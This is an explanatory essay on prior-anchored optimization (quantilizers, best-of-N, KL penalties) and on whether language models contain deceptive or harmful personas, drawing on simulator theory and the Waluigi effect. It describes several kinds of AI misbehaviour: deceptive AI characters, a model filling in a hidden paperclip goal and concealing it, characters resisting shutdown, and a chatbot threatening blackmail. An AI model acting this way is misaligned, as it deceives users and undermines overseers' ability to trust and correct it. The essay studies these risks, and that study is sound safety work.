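# Deceptive and Harmful Characters in a Language Model's Prior: Can Optimization Anchored to the Prior Amplify Them?

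## What is an optimizer anchored to a language model's prior?

An optimizer searches possible outputs for one with a high score. Prior-anchored optimization is a family of methods that limit how far this search can move from a fixed reference, a distribution of outputs that the system's designers regard as ordinary. For text, the reference is usually a language model trained on human writing. Researchers proposed this kind of limit as a safety measure for very capable AI systems, and a closely related method is now a routine part of training chatbots. The safety measure relies on the assumption that the reference's ordinary outputs are usually safe. There is some reason to doubt this, because human writing includes the words of swindlers, manipulators and murderous fictional machines, and a model trained on it can produce similar text.

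### Base models and priors

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts upcoming words by assigning a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", "blue" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. The probability of a whole text is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a small model, built from questions people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley, that predicts each word from only the previous one. Among those questions, a sentence starts with "I" with probability 0.25. "Want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows "want" with 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with 0.5, and the sentence ends after "food" with 0.68. Multiplying these gives "I want English food" a probability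 of about 0.00003. Modern models use far more of the preceding text but multiply probabilities in the same way.

Any single text has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to compare probabilities or add them up. For example, adding up the probabilities of all the replies in which the writer lies gives the chance that a reply drawn at random from the model will contain a lie.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible texts before any optimization for a score. These probabilities depend on context, so a threat is far more likely after the first lines of a ransom note than after the first lines of a recipe.

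### The quantilizer

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give an optimizer a score that stands in for it. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where optimizing such a score went wrong. A program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score by driving in a small circle over a single boost, and it never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew large legs and fell over. In both cases the score was a reasonable guide to ordinary behaviour but failed at the extreme. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives the similar example of a paperclip factory, where output tends to go along with usefulness to the owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is probably doing something the owner would hate. These are examples of Goodhart's law,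 the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Jessica Taylor's remedy was the quantilizer, which she set out in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a research fellow). Her motivating case was an AI that trades stocks for profit and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer has three ingredients:

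- a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, for example the probability that a human would take it;
- a score, which ranks the actions;
- a fraction q, between 0 and 1.

A quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to the base probabilities. Here q is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of actions, which matters when some actions are much rarer than others.

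Suppose a charity asks a system to raise as much money as it can this month, and each action's score is the amount it is expected to raise. The ten candidate actions below and their figures are invented for illustration.

| Action | Expected takings | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send donors false invoices | £90,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
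| Phone past large donors | £40,000 | 9% | 45% | 90% | 0 |
| Run a matched-gift week | £30,000 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Write personal letters | £25,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organize a sponsored run | £18,000 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the newsletter list | £12,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a stall at a street fair | £8,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a bake sale | £5,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up posters | £3,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
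| Do nothing | £0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximizer commits fraud every time, because the score measures only the money raised, not whether the method is legal. The 0.1-quantilizer phones donors nine times in ten. It expects to raise £45,000, compared with £16,700 for a random draw from the base distribution, so it keeps most of the benefit of optimizing. But it also sends the false invoices one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred under the base distribution. That tenfold increase is the largest that q = 0.1 permits. Taylor's guarantee puts the same limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost, which is at most ten times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs are.

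This procedure protects against fraud only because fraud is rare in the base distribution; it has no way to detect fraud. MIRI gives the example of cutting cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal disease. If that is bizarre under the base distribution, a quantilizer trying to cut cancer deaths will seldom do it, even where it scores highly. Taylor's other derivation reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the score is accurate on average over the base distribution but may be very wrong elsewhere. The score can then be wildly wrong about a very rare action without affecting the average much, so a high score for such an action is weak evidence that the action is good.

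Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball table), giving each system a faulty score and judging it by the true one. Systems that simply maximized the faulty score gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers that learned from recorded play did better than the maximizers every time. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the same recordings on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Much of the safety probably came from copying the players, and rather little from the selection added on top, so the choice of base distribution matters a lot.

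### Best-of-N and the KL penalty

Two widely used methods work similarly. The simpler is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base distribution, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a stand-in score. It reports that on WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 samples beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-N behaves much like a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the charity example, the false invoices have a 9.6% chance of appearing at least once in ten draws, and they always score highest when drawn, so best-of-10 commits fraud almost as often as the 0.1-quantilizer.

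The other method changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score (the reward) for each, and adjusts to produce more outputs like those that scored well. This can move the system far from the base distribution, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its base probability. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the table, both of the actions it may still take have become ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats.

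Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a more intuitive reading of the KL divergence. Suppose an observer sees only the actions and wants to know whether the new policy or the base policy produced them. If the new policy did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer should expect to gather. The measure is asymmetric in a way that suits a safety rule. It increases greatly if the new policy often does what the base policy almost never does, but fairly little if the new policy stops doing something the base policy does often. This is why Cohen and colleagues accept that very bad outcomes that are very unlikely under the base policy remain so when the KL divergence is small.

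In the summarization experiments OpenAI's post describes, on models of the GPT-3 generation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need an N of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard form of the penalized objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β fixes the price of each nat. The distribution that does best on this objective has a simple formula:

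new probability of a text ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Training multiplies each text's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. A text that has zero probability under the base model therefore still has zero probability after training. A large β keeps the probabilities close to the base model's, and lowering β gives the reward more influence.

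A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so it behaves the same whether the false invoices would bring in £41,000 or £90,000. Under a KL penalty, how far an action outscores the others also matters. With β at £20,000 per nat, the optimal policy for the charity sends the false invoices about 25% of the time, up from 1%, because that action scores so far above the rest. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

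### Why the anchor is a language model

All of these methods need a trusted base distribution. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, sets the strict requirement that one should be able to sample from it many times without ever getting a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. A list of permitted actions would be too short to be useful, and a general rule for what is permitted would leave things out, as the score does.

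A distribution that can't be written down can still be learned. Taylor had already suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them, and a language model trained on human text is the closest existing approximation to that. Jermyn proposes telling the model that it is a good person with a certain task and that its account of how it will do the task comes next, then sampling that account. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, describes the remaining steps, which are to draw enough samples from a model believed to be safe to estimate where the top few per cent of scores begin, then keep drawing until a sample scores above that threshold. *Quantilization*, LessWrong's reference entry, still calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The main obstacle is the compute required. At q = 0.001 the system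 discards about a thousand samples for each one it keeps, and Jermyn doubts that the gain in capability justifies the compute when a bigger model might provide the same gain with less.

Replacing a trusted human with a language model adds assumptions that the original guarantee did not need. One is that text accurately reflects how people behave, but text gives a skewed picture. Another commenter on the same LessWrong introduction remarks that language models are trained on so much fiction that their predictions of what humans would do are rather inaccurate on some topics. For example, characters in novels regularly poison their rivals, which real people seldom do.

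The writing also has to be harmless enough on average. Carey makes this condition exact for human demonstrations by requiring that the loss on what the designers want but the score leaves out, averaged over the demonstrations, be at most some fixed k. The quantilizer's guarantee then allows a loss of up to k/q. With a handful of careful demonstrators, k may be small, but it is hard to say what k would be for a large part of the public internet. Jermyn's prompt for a good person does not settle this, because someone who is not so good but believes they are good fits the prompt just as well.

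Finally, the model needs to have learned the distribution correctly, including in situations that its training text never covered. Cohen and colleagues argue that it will not have, because a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation lacks the evidence to rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take. It must therefore give those actions some probability, and an optimizer can exploit this to find a policy that stays close to the model's imitation but acts unlike the people.

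### The hazard

The guarantees are all relative to the base distribution. A quantilizer limits harm to a multiple of the harm in that distribution, and a KL penalty discourages departures from it, but neither restricts what the distribution may contain. If a base model sometimes writes as a manipulator or a rogue AI, an optimizer can do so somewhat more often without violating either guarantee. One commenter on Jermyn's post considers the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety fairly minor compared with the danger of a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

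A persona, or character, is a consistent speaker or author whose traits explain a stretch of the text that a model writes. According to simulator theory, producing such characters is what a language model fundamentally does. A persona's prior weight is the share of the prior's probability that belongs to it in a given context. If a harmful persona has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, someone who only samples from the model will encounter it about once in a thousand replies, which may be tolerable in many uses.

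Selection can raise or lower that rate, depending on how the harmful persona's replies score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top 1% of replies by score. If the persona's replies score about as well as other replies, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. If they score badly enough to miss the top 1%, they are never selected, and optimization makes the system safer than plain sampling. If they all land in the top 1%, the persona writes one reply in ten. Prior-anchored optimization is hazardous in this last case, where a character that is rare in the prior scores unusually well and the optimizer raises its share while staying within its limits.

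An openly villainous character is unlikely to become more probable this way, at least when the score rewards help with a task, because the scorer can see the villainy in the text. Jermyn gives a more worrying example. As selection gets harsher, a system asked for excellent biology can move from an able biologist to the same biologist on the best day of their life, then to a deceptive AI pretending to be an able and well-meaning biologist.

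## Does a pretrained language model contain deceptive and harmful characters?

Selection can amplify Jermyn's deceptive AI, which poses as an able biologist, only if the base model already gives it some probability. The main reason to think it does is simulator theory, which treats a language model as producing many characters that write text, rather than as a single agent with its own aims. The theory explains much of the odd behaviour seen in chatbots, but its supporters state it loosely, and most of the experiments behind it are small or indirect. It gives good reason to think that harmful characters have some prior probability, but little indication of how much.

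### Simulators and simulacra

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish a simulator from its simulacra, an idea they credit to a 2022 essay on LessWrong. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that repeatedly draws a word and adds it to the text. The simulacra are the characters who appear in that text. On this account, a simulacrum can have beliefs and goals as a character in a play does, but the simulator has neither, so a chatbot has no true voice that a hostile user could expose by provoking it. After Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot threatened blackmail and declared love. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to training text full of rejected lovers and machines that attack humans to protect themselves, and to conversations that steered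 the model towards those roles.

Unlike an actor who learns one part before the play begins, a language model plays a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters who could have produced the text so far. Each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not fixed on one, and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, all of which fit. A system that records its choice in notes hidden from the player is an exception. Many current systems write out reasoning before they reply, so they can settle on a character in a way that most chatbots of 2023 could not.

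Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea on a small scale. He generated 10,000 short articles for an imaginary encyclopedia, each a list of ten claims by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small neural network to predict the articles without author labels. The articles it produced divided almost evenly among the three kinds of author (31%, 33% and 36%). A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token (a word or part of a word). When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's claims 89% of the time. The network could therefore imitate an author with consistent beliefs, even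 though its output as a whole expressed no consistent set of beliefs.

Lists of claims are much tidier than real prose. Andreas also describes an experiment with text closer to real prose, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the model had not been given star ratings. Forcing the neuron high or low made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The model had learned to infer whether the writer liked the product because this helped it predict the rest of the review.

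In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apply the theory to the assistants that people use now. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant that users talk to. They do not claim that the idea is new, and mostly gather evidence for it. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might write this, but there is no obvious reason to train an assistant to do so.

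The most direct evidence about the prior comes from the internal activity of base models. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. So at least some of these characters are present before assistant training. Researchers have found a similar direction for morally dubious characters, and it also responds to such characters' words in pretraining documents.

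### The mixture formula

The theory has a simple mathematical form:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, pᵢ(x) is the probability that character i would write it, and wᵢ is that character's prior weight. The weights add up to one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) derives such a mixture by treating each component as the language of one source of training text. It then groups the components into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part with weight α. A model with a small α seldom produces the unwanted behaviour when it writes without a prompt.

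A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, a character's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability that it would have written the prompt, divided by the same quantity summed over all the characters:

wᵢ(prompt) = wᵢ pᵢ(prompt) / p(prompt)

Suppose that a model has two characters who could write a letter from a stranger, an honest writer with a weight of 99% and a swindler with a weight of 1%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The letter opens with news that a distant relative has left the reader some money. Honest writers open this way once in 10,000 letters and swindlers once in 50, so the opening is 200 times as likely from a swindler, and the swindler's weight rises from 1% to 67%. The second paragraph could raise that weight further or lower it. Half of swindlers would ask for a fee to release the money, compared with 1% of honest writers, so a request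 for a fee would raise it. Giving the relative's name and the address of a registered law firm would lower it, because half of honest writers would do this, compared with 5% of swindlers.

| The letter so far | Honest writer | Swindler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 99% | 1% |
| News of an inheritance | 33% | 67% |
| News of an inheritance, then a request for a fee | 1% | 99% |
| News of an inheritance, then a name and a registered law firm | 83% | 17% |

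The model can continue the letter without identifying who is writing it. After the first paragraph, it gives a request for a fee a probability of about 34%, which is the average of the two characters' probabilities of making that request, weighted by 67% and 33%. If the model samples the request, the request becomes part of the context, and the swindler then gets nearly all the weight.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make the swindler at most ten times more likely. Over letters in general, this limits the swindler's share to 10%. After an opening about an inheritance, the share is already 67%, so the limit has no effect. That ordinary first paragraph raised the share from 1% to 67%, a larger increase than the quantilizer could have produced.

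It is less clear whether real models update in this way. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on LessWrong, claims only that the updating is roughly Bayesian. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a small test. The experimenters took text that a model had written while playing a role and fed it back to the model under two prompts, one describing the role and one describing a helpful assistant. They recorded the surprisal of each token, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Surprisal started much higher under the assistant prompt than under the role prompt, then fell towards the role prompt's level over the next several dozen tokens. We would expect this pattern if weight were moving from the Assistant to the role as evidence came in.

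*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* rightly calls this reading speculative. The test covered only three roles. It also measured the average surprise over all tokens so far, which falls slowly from a high start even if the model adjusts within a few words. A model that merely copied the style of recent text would probably produce a similar curve.

### Why accurate prediction requires liars

A base model has to predict lies, even though nobody sets out to teach it to lie. Andreas gives an example that involves no malice, a text that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The claim is false and very few people believe it, but to predict the next words well, the model has to work out what else a believer would say. To predict a fraudulent prospectus, it likewise has to work out what someone would say to hide the truth they know.

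Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose one letter in 1,000 in the training text comes from a swindler, but the model gives swindlers a weight of one in a million. The penalty on each swindler's letter is then up to 6.9 nats higher than necessary, and the model can remove this excess only by giving swindlers roughly their true share. Averaged over all the letters, though, the excess is only about 0.006 nats, so removing it is a small gain among everything else the model could improve. Training therefore pushes the model to include rare characters, but only weakly pushes it to get their weights exactly right. A character's prior weight may differ quite a lot from its share of the training text. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* makes a related point, that the weights depend on the network's design and the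 training algorithm as well as on the data.

Predicting a liar well also takes some skill. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model that a crook has prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer convincingly, the model has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage, which requires keeping track of what each buyer knows. Novels, court reports and accounts of famous frauds all contain people who fit their lies to what the listener knows, and a model that predicts such texts well has learned something about how deception works.

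Fiction about AI matters because it applies to the model's own situation. Just as the inheritance letter raises the weight of swindlers, a dialogue with a powerful AI raises the weight of the AIs that people have written about. Shanahan and colleagues name *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*, in which AIs turn on humans to save themselves. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a reminder to itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, then gave the user a harmless answer that did not mention them. Paperclips are the stock example of a misguided goal in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Their explanation that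 the model drew on fictional AIs seems right.

That experiment provides little evidence about how common such a character is in other contexts. The planted opening had already stated a secret goal, so an honest assistant was very unlikely to be the author. The experiment shows which character the model produces once the context implies a scheming AI.

Ordinary characters can have dangerous traits too. Most of the characters who say "I" in the training text are human, and humans want to survive. Shanahan and colleagues therefore expect a model to produce characters who resist being switched off even when nothing in the context suggests a rogue machine. Counting only villains would miss any harmful trait that is common among decent characters.

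### Objections to counting characters

A mathematical weakness of the mixture formula is that the same distribution of texts can usually be divided among characters in several ways. Suppose a model answers a factual question falsely 10% of the time. The three casts of characters below would all produce this rate, but they differ in how often two answers in the same conversation are both false.

| Cast of characters | Weight of those who ever lie | One answer false | Two answers both false |
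|---|---|---|---|
| Some always lie, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Some lie half the time, the rest never do | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone lies one time in ten | 100% | 10% | 1% |

So nobody can work out the prior weight of liars from single answers. Longer conversations help, as the last column shows, because a persona's traits persist and so its lies cluster. But no number of conversations about small sums can distinguish an honest character from one who tells the truth until a large sum is at stake.

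An optimizer works on the probabilities of texts regardless of who wrote them, so the guarantees for quantilizers hold however one assigns the texts to characters. But the characters help predict what else optimization will change. If bold investment advice comes mainly from swindlers, an optimizer that favours bold advice will also make the swindlers' other habits more common, including ones that the score doesn't measure. This need not happen if the boldness and the dishonesty come from different characters.

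A model can be described as containing a population of characters even if, as another objection holds, it has only one internal state that summarizes the text so far. Andreas's toy network had a single state of this kind, since it stored all its information about the author in one list of numbers. An ideal predictor that is unsure who is writing also has a single state, which consists of the weight it gives each possible author. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its simulacra internally. This question matters only if somebody wants to find a harmful character in the network and remove it.

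Some critics dislike the word "simulator" for a related reason, which is that predicting a text can require an ability its writer never used. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. To predict the page perfectly, a model reading from left to right would have to factor each number, which is very hard. So prediction is not always a matter of re-enacting the writer, and a good predictor may contain machinery that belongs to no character.

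A model could also do harm without simulating a harmful character, which is more worrying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never answers questions about the Olympics, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. An optimizer could in principle produce this result by reweighting characters who are all honest, and a search for deceptive personas would find none.

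Plots raise a similar difficulty. A model may simulate a story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted, which Marks and colleagues compare to the television series *Breaking Bad*. The assistant has no bad intentions at the start. The danger comes from where the plot leads, so if it can be attributed to anyone, it is to the implied author. The formula would still hold if each component of the mixture were a whole story. But the components would then no longer be characters with fixed traits, and those fixed traits made the theory useful for prediction.

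### After assistant training

Simulator theory describes base models, and the systems that people use have had a great deal of further training. Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down at that point. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how far it does:

- The operating-system view holds that the trained model remains a neutral engine, and that any goals belong to the characters it runs. The engine has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics have.
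- The shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, holds that the model itself has become an agent with alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- The router view lies between these. Training has added a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears, and this mechanism may serve a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping the user engaged.

Some observations favour the operating-system view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request without the usual chat formatting for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were a file of computer code, much as a base model would, instead of writing the poem.

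Other results are harder to explain as pure prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a probability puzzle, a kind of task it tends to choose, and if it lands tails, the model will have to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when asked to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat.

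Marks and colleagues reply with a milder explanation, that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including other characters' lines, without the engine having acquired any goals. They acknowledge that their results don't decide between this explanation and the shoggoth view. The results do rule out the strict claim that a trained assistant still only predicts human text, with some characters made more likely and others less likely.

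Further training may also damage the characters a model can play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on the narrow task of writing insecure code. Each model answered a questionnaire about moral views while playing 100 different people, with every question repeated ten times. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after the same amount of training on secure code. The characters also became less consistent. Across four families of models, a measure of agreement between repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

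Most of the loss of consistency therefore also occurred with harmless training, and averaging over the two kinds of code would hide how much worse the extreme answers became with insecure code. In one of the models, Costa and Vicente also found that the internal states for 1,000 personas varied along fewer dimensions after insecure-code training. If they are right, training can make characters less distinct as well as change their weights, so the mixture formula with fixed characters is only an approximation.

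How much this matters depends on which model the optimizer is anchored to. If it is anchored to the base model, later training can't change the reference distribution. But developers often anchor to a model that has already had some assistant training. That model may assign the swindler a lower probability than the base model does, but it may also have tendencies that didn't come from human authors.

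### Measurements

Plenty of evidence shows that models produce bad text when the context invites it. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot made only by prompting a base model is liable to be toxic or unsafe. Andreas discusses a test by Lin and colleagues, who wrote questions for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who answered after careful thought, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt gave any information about the questions.

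A few lines of context changed the rate of truthful answers by a factor of about three, as simulator theory predicts. But the experiment is better evidence of mistaken characters than of deceitful ones, because someone who repeats an urban legend usually believes it. Even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42% of the answers were untruthful, so either the prompt didn't elicit a reliable character or the model lacked the knowledge to simulate one.

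*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a more general measure, persona expression, for a given trait, question and set of instructions. A scorer rates how strongly each sampled reply shows the trait, and persona expression is the average of these ratings. It can be low under the normal assistant instructions and high when the model is instructed to show the trait. A model that never sounds manipulative in ordinary use may therefore still be able to write as a manipulator.

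Tests of how well models play villains have the same limitation. A convincing performance shows that the model can produce the character, but not how often it would do so unprompted. If the model has had assistant training, a poor performance is hard to interpret because that training may have suppressed the behavior. The fairest test of the prior would count how often a base model produces villains in contexts that don't call for them.

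Such counting takes many samples when a character is rare. If the true rate of some behaviour is 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 1 in a million, it takes about three million. Importance sampling reduces the number needed. The tester draws from an altered version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose 5% of the altered model's replies are threats, and the alteration made each of those replies 1,000 times as likely. The estimated rate for the original model is 5% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to find it. But the alteration has to make every important kind of threat more common. If it misses one, the estimate will usually be too low.

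Another approach is to extrapolate. The tester estimates, for each of a few thousand prompts, the probability that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. Nearly all of these probabilities will be tiny, but the largest ones tend to follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. The tester extends this pattern to the millions of prompts that users will send, to forecast the worst cases without having to find them. The forecast is reliable only if the pattern continues.

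Both methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output, which is not the same as a character's weight. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains an obvious attempt at manipulation, and that all of these come from a manipulative persona that makes such an attempt in only one of every 20 replies. The persona's weight is then 2%, twenty times the rate that a tester would observe. The observed rate can also overstate the weight of manipulators if honest characters sometimes say manipulative things by accident.

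No one seems to have published a measurement of the total prior weight of harmful characters in any language model. Measuring it would first require choosing which contexts to average over, since the swindler in the example above has a weight of 1% across all letters and 67% across letters that open with an inheritance. It would also require a rule for deciding which texts belong to the same character. The hardest characters to measure would be those who behave well whenever the score could detect misbehavior, because their replies look like everyone else's.

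## Does asking for a good character make its opposite more likely?

Jermyn's prompt describes a good character to get good behaviour from a base model. In March 2023 Cleo Nardo argued, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, that this can backfire, because text that introduces a hero also prepares the reader for a villain. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. By Nardo's definition, the effect is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

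LessWrong's reference entry, *Waluigi Effect*, has a looser definition, that a prompt can easily switch a model from one personality to its opposite. A model could fit this definition even if training had made the switch harder. Testing Nardo's version requires comparing the model before and after training, and most of the evidence people offered in 2023 lacks that comparison.

### Why a hero might bring a villain

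According to Nardo, a prompt that introduces Alice as a smart, honest assistant should improve the answers. Introducing Professor Smith did so in the test by Lin and colleagues. But if the prompt praises Jane too much, giving her an IQ of 9,000 and perfect honesty, the text looks like bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to move the plot along. Adding a line that the story is completely true doesn't help, since bad fiction can contain that line too. This explanation is plausible, but as one commenter complained, Nardo didn't compare the results of plain questions, modest praise and absurd praise.

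The main example is a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants. Bob eagerly agrees and adds that a full English breakfast is the only one for a patriot like him. Bob may be sincere, but a reader who met this exchange on the first page of a novel might suspect that he lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast, secretly loves croissants, and is telling the police what they want to hear. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretending Bob a waluigi. A model that continues the dialogue has to give some weight to both.

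Nardo offers three explanations and regards them as one idea in different words. The simplest is that rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them. A model that has learned this pattern will apply it to new rules, including the ones in its own prompt.

Another explanation is that specifying a character takes many details, while reversing it only requires changing a few traits to their opposites. Nardo measures the information needed to specify a character in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the character's prior weight. A character with a prior weight of one in a million takes about 20 bits. If its opposite has a one in eight chance of appearing once the character is in the text, specifying the opposite takes only three more bits, when it might have taken another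 20 from scratch.

Stories also pair protagonists with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, so a viewer can partly predict Cruella de Vil, who is cruel, hates dogs and wants their fur.

The argument about information is the weakest of these. One commenter counted tokens: naming Captain Picard of *Star Trek* takes two and making him evil takes one more, so the reversal is a third of the description and not a trivial addition. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a response from September 2023, adds that the argument doesn't work for simple traits. A base model already knows what "kind" and "unkind" mean, and either is easy to request, so asking for kindness first shouldn't make unkindness any easier to get. If the effect exists, it should appear mainly with elaborate characters that are hard to specify.

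According to the same response, most properties probably don't have an exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist. The only opposite of a chatbot that answers every question with "plant :3" is a chatbot that doesn't. This matters for safety because the possible opposites of an honest, capable assistant include a skilled liar, a fool and someone who refuses to talk, and only the liar is a serious threat.

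A villain's probability is also separate from how villainous he is. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* gives well-known stories rough scores out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* gets 10 and 10, *Game of Thrones* gets 2 and 8, and many children's stories get about 7 and 1. These scores are only one reader's impressions, but they give little reason to expect that a better hero always brings a worse villain.

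Even if Nardo is right about how stories work, the effect on the model's behaviour can go either way. Suppose that Bob could be one of three people before he speaks. (The figures are invented.)

| Who Bob is | Weight before he speaks | Chance that he would say these lines | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who hates croissants | 1% | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Someone who loves them and hides it | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 9% |
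| Someone with nothing against them | 98.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

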